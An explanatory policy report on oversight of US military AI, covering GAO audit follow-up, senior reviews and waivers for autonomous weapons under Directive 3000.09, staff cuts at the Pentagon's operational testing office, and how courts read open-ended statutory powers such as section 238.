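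Closing the recommendation was reasonable if the aim was to give military users somewhere to build AI, since the CDAO reported that individuals and programs across the department had adopted the replacements. Insisting on a plan for an abandoned platform would have made no sense. But someone who counts closed recommendations would wrongly conclude that the department had carried out the plan GAO asked for.

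The seventh recommendation, on who is responsible for what, may be the most important for safety. When offices disagree over who must test a model or report a fault, each can assume another will do it. The department expected to publish the CDAO's charter by October 2024 and a directive on responsibilities soon afterwards. It issued the charter a month late, then moved the CDAO elsewhere in the hierarchy before publishing the directive.

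If the department meets its new date of April 2027, the fix will have taken five years from publication. The directive would come about two months before the section 1533 team must finish its framework for assessing AI models. That framework depends on cooperation among the same offices.

Reorganizations therefore delayed two fixes, the acquisition guidance in 2021 and the directive in 2025. Each reorganization may have been sensible, but officials who keep moving the responsible office also keep postponing the fixes, and GAO can do little more than record the new completion dates.

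### Plans and behavior

All 21 recommendations call for the department to produce a plan, policy, definition or procedure, or to assign responsibility. None calls for it to measure how often a model makes mistakes, correct a model or stop using one. The department could carry out every recommendation and still not know whether a targeting model that performed well in desert tests was mistaking farm vehicles for missile launchers in a wet country.

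GAO has good reason to start with paperwork. Nobody can test a system that is missing from the inventory, and a contract without performance requirements, like Maven's early ones, leaves the government little to enforce when a model fails. GAO is also answering the questions that committees ask. In the House report that led to the strategy audit, lawmakers asked about the department's "resources, capabilities, and plans", and GAO's findings were mostly about plans.

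GAO could do more to examine how AI systems work in use. Its 2021 accountability framework for AI has four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. The last two concern what a system does in use, but GAO applied the framework to the department's strategy. It closed its first recommendation partly because the 2023 strategy includes the four principles, though a strategy can include monitoring before the department monitors any systems.

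The audit of 13 purchases came closest to examining how models behave. Officials at every agency GAO examined said they had difficulty deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist. Emergency management officials had noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, but did not document what they told the vendor. GAO learned of such faults by interviewing officials and did not run its own tests.

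A committee could ask for a narrower and more useful audit that compares one system's test results, such as Maven's, with its errors in operations. GAO seems to have adequate access for this, since it worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities when choosing military purchases to examine, and its Navy audit was secret from the start. Finding enough auditors who understand machine learning may be harder than getting access. GAO would also need records of errors, which the military may not keep, and would rely heavily on the operational testing office, which it has reviewed separately.

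The Pentagon is exempt from some checks that apply to civilian agencies, including the requirement that most agencies publish an inventory of their uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a government-wide audit, compared 20 agencies' inventories with the information required and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. The audit excluded the Pentagon because GAO had recently reported on the department.

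### Would more oversight slow the work?

Military officials raised this objection most clearly in the audit of research oversight. GAO had suggested that Congress give the under secretary for research and engineering "budget certification authority". The services would have to submit their research budgets to the under secretary by January 31 of the year before the budget takes effect. The under secretary would judge whether each budget was adequate, and the department would have to tell the defense committees about any that were not.

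The Army, Navy and Air Force all disagreed, citing delays, less autonomy and more work. Army officials said several reviews already covered their research budget, and the under secretary's office could comment in some of them. Navy officials described an 11-month process and expected another round of data requests to add little. Air Force officials said the under secretary's office already received more data than it had the resources to analyze.

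The Air Force's point is the strongest, because an office that cannot read the reports it already receives will not improve its oversight by getting more. The underlying worry about speed is also legitimate, since a project can already wait almost two years between a service's proposal and its funding, which is a long time in AI.

GAO stood by its suggestion, replying that Congress had already given the same power to three other parts of the department, for testing facilities, cybersecurity and information technology. It also argued that the under secretary could not see the full range of the services' work without this power. Officials in the under secretary's office called the power the least intrusive option that would let them do their job. Neither side estimated how long certification would take, and GAO did not report whether the three existing reviews had caused delays.

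Congress has contributed to the problem. In 2016 it gave the new under secretary the power to supervise how the department allocates research money, but it removed that wording in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020. GAO is in effect asking Congress to restore part of that power.

The objection is weaker when applied to GAO's work in general. In several of the audits, GAO criticizes the department for moving too slowly. In the Navy audit, it wanted the service to copy the quick, repeated cycles of design and testing that commercial companies use. The lack of purchasing guidance did not speed up the department's buyers, since officials at all the agencies GAO examined in 2026 said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own. Clear rules, written once, would probably have saved them time. Audits do take up officials' time, as the 200 interviews for the Navy report suggest, but that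 matters little compared with a billion-dollar program buying the wrong thing.

### The dispute over GAO's standing

GAO's influence depends on agencies accepting its right to ask questions, and the Trump administration has challenged its standing. In May 2025 GAO concluded that the Department of Transportation had broken the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 by suspending a program to build electric vehicle chargers. The act restricts the executive's power to withhold money that Congress has provided. The White House budget office rejected the conclusion, and in September its director, Russell Vought, said publicly that GAO should not exist.

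The dispute was about spending, and GAO later published three of its seven defense AI audits in 2026. The department still comments on drafts, agrees with recommendations and supplies completion dates. But the budget director, who can block some GAO lawsuits for records, now openly opposes the agency. A Pentagon official who wanted to withhold test data on an AI system would have less reason to fear a lawsuit than under a neutral director.

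An agency can also obstruct an audit by answering late or sending incomplete files. GAO's best remedy is then to turn to the committee that requested the audit, which can call agency officials to a hearing or withhold money until the records arrive.

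## Who checks AI weapons before they are used?

GAO's audits of defense AI mostly cover plans and purchases and usually come after the main decisions. The Pentagon has two checks that should come earlier, before troops use a weapon that can choose its own targets. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, and the operational testing office oversees how the armed services test them.

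Congress created the testing office by statute, but the directive is the department's own policy. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and the department replaced it with a new version in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Congress has ordered the department to report on its reviews of autonomous weapons but has not required the reviews by law, so the department can weaken or drop them without a vote in Congress.

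### Which weapons need senior review

Who checks an AI weapon before it is used depends on what its operator does, however advanced the software is. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once someone activates it, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has picked. The operator may pick a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class of target. A missile that homes in on the tank its operator chose is semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

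Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Autonomous weapons do, with these exceptions:

- Weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. An operator must supervise them, and they may attack only objects, such as incoming missiles.
- Supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects.
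- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which presumably includes jammers.

The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. For example, it would not cover an AI system that attacked enemy computer networks on its own.

A weapon that already has approval needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Nobody has defined "substantially", and the armed service that owns the weapon makes the first judgment. A working group of officials from across the department can advise, but only when the service asks. If a company updates a drone's software every month, the drone might behave very differently after a year even if no single update looked substantial. The directive partly addresses this risk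 by requiring new tests after software changes, which makes the testers' work more important.

### Two sets of signatures

An autonomous weapon that the department develops and then fields needs two approvals. Three officials must sign each time.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they must verify, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design lets people exercise judgment over the use of force; the weapon accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets; test plans exist; lawyers have done a preliminary review |
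| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests cover realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures; engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct its behavior; someone will monitor it in use; lawyers have finished their review |

The officials mostly judge plans at the first stage and evidence at the second. The two under secretaries who sign only once run the offices that oversee weapons development and purchasing. The policy chief and the Vice Chairman have less of a stake in any one program, which gives the process some independence, but nobody outside the department has a vote.

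The rules on fielding are fairly strict. "Fielding" means putting a weapon into operational use, however it was purchased, so a drone bought through the middle tier of acquisition still needs the second approval. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. A unit that tried out a prototype in a war zone would have to decide whether that use was experimental or operational.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the reviews work or whether the officials have ever rejected a weapon. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of "any particular weapon system" (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). That December the department had still not confirmed that any weapon had entered the process (DefenseScoop, *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps*, 2023), and in June 2026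 it was still saying little about the subject (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As in section 238, the department decides what is appropriate. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term" because the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the setting.

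The rule requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote. No one has to approve each shot. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of desert, finds no civilians and sends drones to destroy any armored vehicle there during the next hour. That would probably meet the standard, but the same order for a city probably would not.

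There is a good case for this flexibility. A weapon that needs approval for every shot stops working if an enemy jams the radio link, and no operator could approve each shot against a hundred incoming missiles. An operator with two seconds to press a confirmation button may also exercise less judgment than a commander who spent an hour studying the target area. But the same flexibility means Congress can hardly ever show that the department has broken the rule.

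Some of the directive's other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching off its functions.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defense official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited the directive in support. The phrase "in the loop" usually refers to semi-autonomous weapons, where an operator picks the targets, but the directive also allows weapons without such an operator if they pass review. The official may have described current practice accurately, but the department could change that practice without breaking its policy.

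### Waivers, and what Congress asked to know

The deputy secretary can waive both approvals in cases of "urgent military need", and any of the four officials who sign them can request a waiver. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review once the emergency is over. A waiver removes the senior approvals and the list of points to verify, but other parts of the directive still require the armed services to test the weapon and have lawyers review it.

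Congress has attached reporting requirements to the directive in three successive defense acts:

- The act for fiscal year 2024, in U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251*, requires a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, with the reasons for it.
- The act for fiscal year 2025, in U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, requires a yearly report from December 31, 2025 to December 31, 2029. The department must list the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, exempted by waiver, begun reviewing or declined to approve.
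- The act for fiscal year 2026, in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, requires written notice within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the department expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified, though the department can add a classified annex.

Basumallik and colleagues call this a prime example of Congress building on its own earlier requirements. The list of weapons that failed review may be the most useful item, because it would show whether the senior officials ever refuse approval. The waiver notice is the most durable, because Congress put it in the U.S. Code with no expiration date and extended it to "any successor directive" so that the department cannot avoid it by renaming the policy.

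All three requirements still depend on categories that the department controls. If the department changed its directive to exempt every drone that attacks only vehicles, such drones could enter service without a review or a waiver. The committees would get no waiver notice and the drones would not appear in the yearly report, so the briefing on the changed directive might be the only warning Congress received.

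### One waiver, day by day

In a hypothetical case, an enemy starts jamming the links to US drones, and a company offers software that lets the drones find and attack rocket launchers by themselves. On March 1, 2027, the deputy secretary waives the senior reviews. The waiver is expected to last 180 days but lasts longer.

| Day | Date | What happens | What the law requires Congress to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
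| 0 | March 1, 2027 | The deputy secretary signs the waiver | Nothing yet |
| 5 | March 6, 2027 | Units start using the drones in combat | Nothing yet |
| 30 | March 31, 2027 | The notice falls due | The reason, the weapon and the expected end, August 28 |
| 180 | August 28, 2027 | The deputy secretary extends the waiver with no end date | Nothing clearly required |
| 305 | December 31, 2027 | A yearly report falls due | That the weapon received a waiver on March 1 |
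| 671 | December 31, 2028 | The next yearly report falls due | Possibly nothing, since it covers only the time since the last one |
| 1,036 | December 31, 2029 | The last yearly report falls due | Possibly nothing |

The drones could be used in combat for 25 days before the congressional committees had to be notified. In the Iran campaign, US forces struck roughly 4,000 or more targets every 30 days, though not necessarily with autonomous weapons, so many strikes could take place before a notice arrives.

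In the notice, the department also does not have to report the weapon's test results, say which official asked for the waiver or confirm that lawyers have finished their review. A committee that wanted those facts would have to ask for them.

The larger gap opens in August, because Section 1061 sets the deadline by "the date on which the waiver is issued" and does not mention extensions. A cautious Pentagon lawyer might treat an extension as a new waiver and send a second notice, but another could decide that the first notice was enough. In that case, anyone relying on the first notice would believe the waiver had ended. By the end of 2028, the weapon might not appear on any current list unless the department had submitted it for an ordinary review.

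Basumallik and colleagues propose requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and regular updates on waivers with no end date. This would add very little work for the department, since someone has to decide on the extension anyway. A committee aide could also call the department on August 28, although officials now need permission to talk to Congress.

### The order to rewrite the directive

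On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review of it every year. Both requirements appear in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also directs the department to buy advanced models faster. The memorandum came a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

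The memorandum gives little detail about what the new directive should contain. The directive must account for fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command and fit the president's general policy. That policy calls for both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing of AI systems, so a drafter could cite it to support either cutting the senior reviews or keeping them.

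Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, was worried about the pace and wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). He warned that an accident abroad could cost US forces their access to foreign bases or airspace, so an adversary would have a reason to cause one by tampering with a hastily fielded system. He asked for answers by June 26 and had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he wrote.

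Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had written it to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, expected any AI policy to be out of date within six months, which is a reasonable argument for the yearly review. Frequent revisions also give officials more chances to loosen the rules, though each change requires a new briefing to Congress.

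It is unclear whether the department met the September 3 deadline. The update was still pending on July 24, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for modest changes to the definitions. No public announcement of a new directive had surfaced by early December. This is some evidence that the department has not finished, because it announced the 2023 version openly and released the text. The evidence is not conclusive, because the president also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, and the briefing that section 251 requires would leave no public record. If the department issued the update on the deadline, the committees should have received that briefing by October 3.

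Meanwhile, the department is building an organization to use these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027 as the new command's start date. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would presumably include buying weapons. The memo's signatories plan to consult Congress by the end of December 2026, but add that without legislation the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." In that case, the department would rely on its existing general powers, as it did for Replicator.

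The 2023 directive was not written with such a command in mind. It bars all combatant commanders from using autonomous weapons that lack required approval, but it makes the military departments, U.S. Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons for approval. A revised directive would be the natural place to specify who submits a weapon that the new command buys for itself.

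### A smaller testing office

A weapon that skips senior review under a waiver still has to pass its tests, so the quality of testing matters most in those cases. Under the directive, the operational testing office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons. It also approves the test plans of the largest purchasing programs and of others on its oversight list. For the remaining programs, the armed service buying the weapon largely checks its own work.

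Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. Its director reports to both the Secretary and Congress. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop redundant functions and any not required by law. He cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. He projected savings of $300 million a year and said the change would make the forces more lethal and efficient.

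GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results between January and June 2026. Military Times (2026) reports its main figures:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered; staffing at 45 in September 2025 |
| Weapons programs on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Middle-tier programs on the list | Not reported | 15 of about 110 in February 2026 |

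The office lost staff faster than programs, going from about two programs per civilian post before the order to nearly four afterwards. Staff told GAO they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database. The reorganization abolished the directorate for emerging technologies, although the office added units for cyber and space.

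The shorter list is an inexact measure of the damage, because some programs left it after finishing testing and others because the department had canceled or merged them. But the list had held between 237 and 266 programs for four years before it fell by 92 in one year. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees asked how much the staff cuts had contributed.

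The middle-tier figure matters more for AI weapons because that route suits drones and other fast-changing technology. The office oversees roughly one in seven middle-tier programs, although Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid operational tests that the law requires for programs on other routes. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether the law should require the office to oversee middle-tier programs.

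GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It found no weapon in the field with faults that the office had missed. This is only mildly reassuring, because undocumented faults are hard for auditors to find six months later.

Congress has had trouble getting the department's own account. In the explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriations act, it told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026, which may be partly because the instruction was not in the statute. By July 31 the department had also removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter. The lawmakers demanded that the department restore the reports and asked 26 questions, including what analysis the $300 million figure was based on.

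### The department's case for speed

Hegseth has defended accepting more risk in testing and purchasing. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Acquisition risk is the chance that the department buys something that works badly, and operational risk is the chance that troops die or lose a battle because they lack something they need. In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, he applied the same reasoning to AI, treating slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

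The argument is strongest for defense against drones. Troops under attack from cheap drones need protection within weeks, and a defense that works most of the time is much better than none. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force told Vincent (2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*) that the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

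But the directive already exempts most supervised defenses against drones from senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in any other urgent case. Speed is therefore little reason to weaken reviews of weapons that hunt for targets. These weapons can kill people who were never a threat if they malfunction, whereas a faulty defensive gun may let a drone through.

Cutting testers also makes Hegseth's trade harder to judge. Officials can sensibly accept a known 10 percent chance that a weapon fails, but with fewer independent tests they are more likely to accept a risk of unknown size. Testing need not be slow. Testers who join at the design stage can find faults while they are still cheap to fix. But a December 2025 GAO audit, cited in the lawmakers' letter, found that the department's policies for its main purchasing routes largely failed to involve testers early. According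 to the letter, the department had not carried out any of the audit's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

### Software that suggests targets

The directive was designed mainly for weapons, and it does not clearly cover AI that helps people choose targets, which is most of the AI the military used in Iran.

Suppose engineers train a model to recognize missile launchers in drone video. If they put it in a drone that attacks whatever it recognizes, the drone needs six signatures from senior officials before it can be used in battle. If the model instead lists launchers on an office screen and an officer approves each strike, it needs none. The directive treats "cuing potential targets to operators" and ranking chosen targets as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, and it does not cover software that is not part of any weapon. Whichever category the office system falls into, senior officials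 do not review it, though its errors could kill as many people as the drone's.

This distinction rests on the officer's judgment, which depends on time and information. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on those attacks at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target. But the pace does suggest that officers had to rely on much of what the software gave them.

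Early in the same campaign, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labeled a military facility, reportedly because the data was outdated. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system caused the mistake, and people made similar ones long before AI. But the case shows that human approval does not catch an error when the person approving relies on the same wrong label the software uses.

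*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

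Deciding which software counts as a weapon is difficult. Planners have long used databases and maps to choose targets, and general-purpose models now summarize the intelligence behind almost every decision. If all of these tools counted as weapons, the Vice Chairman would have to approve changes to office software, and would soon be approving them without proper review. A narrower rule could cover only software that names or ranks specific targets, and require a new review when its developer replaces the underlying model. Companies update models so often that reviewers would still need a quick standard test, which neither the directive nor the department's purchasing rules yet provide.

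The assessments that section 1533 requires by January 2028 may fill part of the gap. Until then, the CDAO both supplies Maven to the forces and, under directive 3000.09, is in charge of guidance on testing AI in weapons.

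## What limits do courts set on open-ended powers?

The directive on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own policy, so outsiders can seldom enforce it in court. Statutes and the Constitution do bind the department, and judges decide what they mean. Since 1935, the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for delegating too much power. But presidents of both parties have lost cases because the statutes they relied on did not grant the power they claimed, including a February 2026 case over tariffs.

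### The constitutional test

The Supreme Court's test for these powers comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the president adjust tariffs to offset differences between domestic and foreign production costs, and an importer objected that only Congress could set taxes. Chief Justice William Howard Taft upheld the law because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" for the president to follow. The president could change a rate only toward a figure that officials could in theory calculate.

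In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a law meant to end the Great Depression. The provision at issue in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* let the president ban shipments of certain oil but gave no criterion for doing so. The one in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* let him approve "codes of fair competition" for any trade, with little guidance beyond a wish to revive the economy. Since then the Court has accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest".

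Justice Neil Gorsuch tried to tighten the test in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had required sex offenders to register and let the attorney general decide how the requirement applied to the about half a million people convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld the law, and Justice Elena Kagan warned that if this delegation was invalid, "then most of Government is unconstitutional". Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself when it regulates private conduct. Under his approach, it could still let officials fill in details, make a rule depend on facts that officials find, or assign them work that is not legislative, such as tasks within the president's own powers. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined him, and Justice Samuel Alito said he was willing to reconsider the test in another case.

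No majority has formed for the stricter approach. The next major challenge to reach the Supreme Court, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a charge on phone bills. In 1996 Congress required phone companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue to get the rate they pay, which was 25.2 percent in early 2022. The nonprofit Consumers' Research asked for a rate of zero and then sued, arguing that Congress had given up its power to tax without setting a rate or a cap. An appeals court ruled for the nonprofit, holding that Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC, combined with the FCC's reliance on a private company for estimates, violated the Constitution.

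The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency has to pursue and the boundaries of its power, and she found both. The policy was to bring people in underserved places the services most Americans already have. One boundary was the word "sufficient", which she read to mean enough and no more than enough. The FCC could also subsidize only services that were widely used, affordable and essential to education, health or safety.

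Kagan also addressed two features that often appear in technology laws. Congress had defined universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the challengers said let the FCC redefine its own job. She replied that a program defined as a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago, and that the FCC still had to apply the same criteria to each new service. Congress had also listed six principles and let the FCC add others. Kagan accepted this catch-all because any addition had to be consistent with the rest of the statute, so the FCC could use it only to restrict itself further. She left open whether two other provisions, on "advanced" and "additional" services, would survive a challenge.

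The separate opinions suggest that military delegations are even safer, because the justices who worry most about delegation worry less about it in military matters. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had earlier seemed open to a stricter test, wrote that the nondelegation doctrine has "an even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy, where the president has powers of his own. Gorsuch dissented with Thomas and Alito, but he agreed in a footnote in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* that delegations historically posed fewer problems in foreign affairs.

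### Winning the case with a narrower power

The FCC won in 2025 but was left with less freedom than it had claimed. Since 1997 it had maintained that it must consider every criterion in the statute but need not satisfy them all. Kagan treated the main criteria as mandatory, which the government's lawyer had already conceded. Gorsuch complained that the Court had rewritten the law to save it. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), a Cato Supreme Court Review article that supports a stricter test, describes a continuing pattern in which the Court rescues statutes through interpretation.

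Kagan relied partly on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which the Supreme Court (2024) overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision. Under *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an unclear statute even if they preferred another. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may learn from the agency's experience.

This change matters less for catch-all clauses than it might seem. The Court acknowledged that the best reading of a statute may be that it gives the agency discretion, and it named "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that leave agencies flexibility. A judge then has to define the limits of the power and check that the agency made a reasoned decision within them. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided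 to regulate without considering cost, and the Court ruled that no sensible reading of "appropriate" allowed that. The agency had to consider cost but kept wide discretion over how to weigh it.

Courts have not settled how closely judges should examine agencies' discretion. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, list this among the questions that *Loper Bright* left open. They are lawyers at the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favors tighter limits on agencies.

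### What "other measures" can include

Judges often use the surrounding words to decide how far a catch-all reaches. One version of this rule, *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"), limits a general phrase at the end of a list to things like those on the list. For example, a sign that bans "cars, trucks, motorcycles and other vehicles" from a park probably does not ban strollers.

The rule decided whether a national ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic could continue. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had based the ban on a 1944 public health law. The law's first sentence allows regulations that officials judge necessary to stop disease from spreading between states or from abroad. The second sentence, which the blog Administrative Law Matters reproduces, lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of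 infected animals or articles, "and other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". The government reasoned that the ban was necessary because evicted people move in with others and spread the virus.

In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to reject the CDC's claim that the statute let it ban evictions. The Court read the statute's second sentence as examples showing what the first meant. Each listed measure acts directly on the disease by finding or destroying what carries it, while an eviction ban affects infection only indirectly. If an indirect effect were enough, the Court observed, the CDC could order free grocery deliveries to sick people's homes. The Sixth Circuit had reached the same conclusion a month earlier in *Tiger Lily, LLC v. HUD* (2021).

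Judges disagreed about this reading. The federal appeals court in Washington had accepted the government's view that the first sentence was enough by itself. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, also thought its plain meaning covered evictions. He reasonably argued that Congress used broad words because nobody can predict what an epidemic will require, which is also why Congress gives the Pentagon open-ended powers over AI. The majority answered that the broader the power an agency claims, the more clearly Congress must grant it.

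### Major questions and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, courts presume that Congress itself makes decisions of vast economic or political significance, and they expect clear wording before concluding that it delegated one to an agency. They are especially skeptical when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old law. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules as permission to cancel $430 billion of debt.

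The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency "regulate" imports, among other things. Starting in February 2025, President Trump used it to impose tariffs on most imports, at rates that reached 145 percent for most Chinese goods. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs.

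The binding part of the decision rests on an ordinary reading of the statute. "Regulate" is one of nine verbs in the same passage, along with "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", and none of the others lets a president raise revenue. The government could not name any statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the act partly unconstitutional.

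Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that this part of Roberts's opinion is not binding. Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented because he thought that "regulate" includes tariffs and that the doctrine should not apply to a foreign affairs statute.

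Roberts rejected an exception for foreign affairs because the president has no power of his own over tariffs in peacetime. The president does have independent powers as commander in chief, so that reasoning would not clearly apply to a weapon. Three justices have said that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, three prefer not to use it, and three have not said whether it covers military decisions. A challenge to an autonomous weapons program that relied on the doctrine would probably fail. An argument from the wording of the statute would have a better chance. In November 2025, a *Harvard Law Review* comment, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, made the same prediction about challenges to the tariffs.

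The case also shows how long it can take to win in court. The Court ruled 384 days after Trump announced the first of these tariffs, and lower courts let them stay in force while the case went on. Trump then announced new tariffs under a trade law that caps them at 15 percent and 150 days. The ruling was still worthwhile because it replaced an unlimited power with a limited one.

### How a court might read section 238

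These steps can be applied to section 238, under which a Pentagon official helps develop "appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" for AI "in operational situations". Suppose the department cites the clause to justify two policies. One lets drone units attack vehicles in cities without a person approving each target, and the other orders AI companies to hand over their models' weights.

| Question for the court | Drones in cities | Order to hand over weights |
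|---|---|---|
| Did Congress set a general policy and boundaries? | Probably yes, since the clause concerns the department's own use of AI | Probably yes, if the court reads the clause narrowly |
| Is this one of the "other policies"? | Probably yes | No |
| Is it "appropriate"? | Mostly for the department to decide | No need to ask |
| Do major questions matter? | Probably not | They would reinforce the answer |
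| Who could sue? | Hardly anyone | The companies |

The constitutional test stops neither policy. The main limit comes from the neighboring words "ethical" and "legal," which describe rules that guide the department's own conduct. An order to take a company's property is not that kind of rule, just as a ban on evictions is nothing like fumigation. But the drone policy is a rule about how the department uses AI in combat, which is the subject Congress named. Only if someone managed to bring a case could a judge ask whether officials had considered the danger to civilians, as *Michigan v. EPA* required the EPA to consider cost.

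### Why military cases rarely get that far

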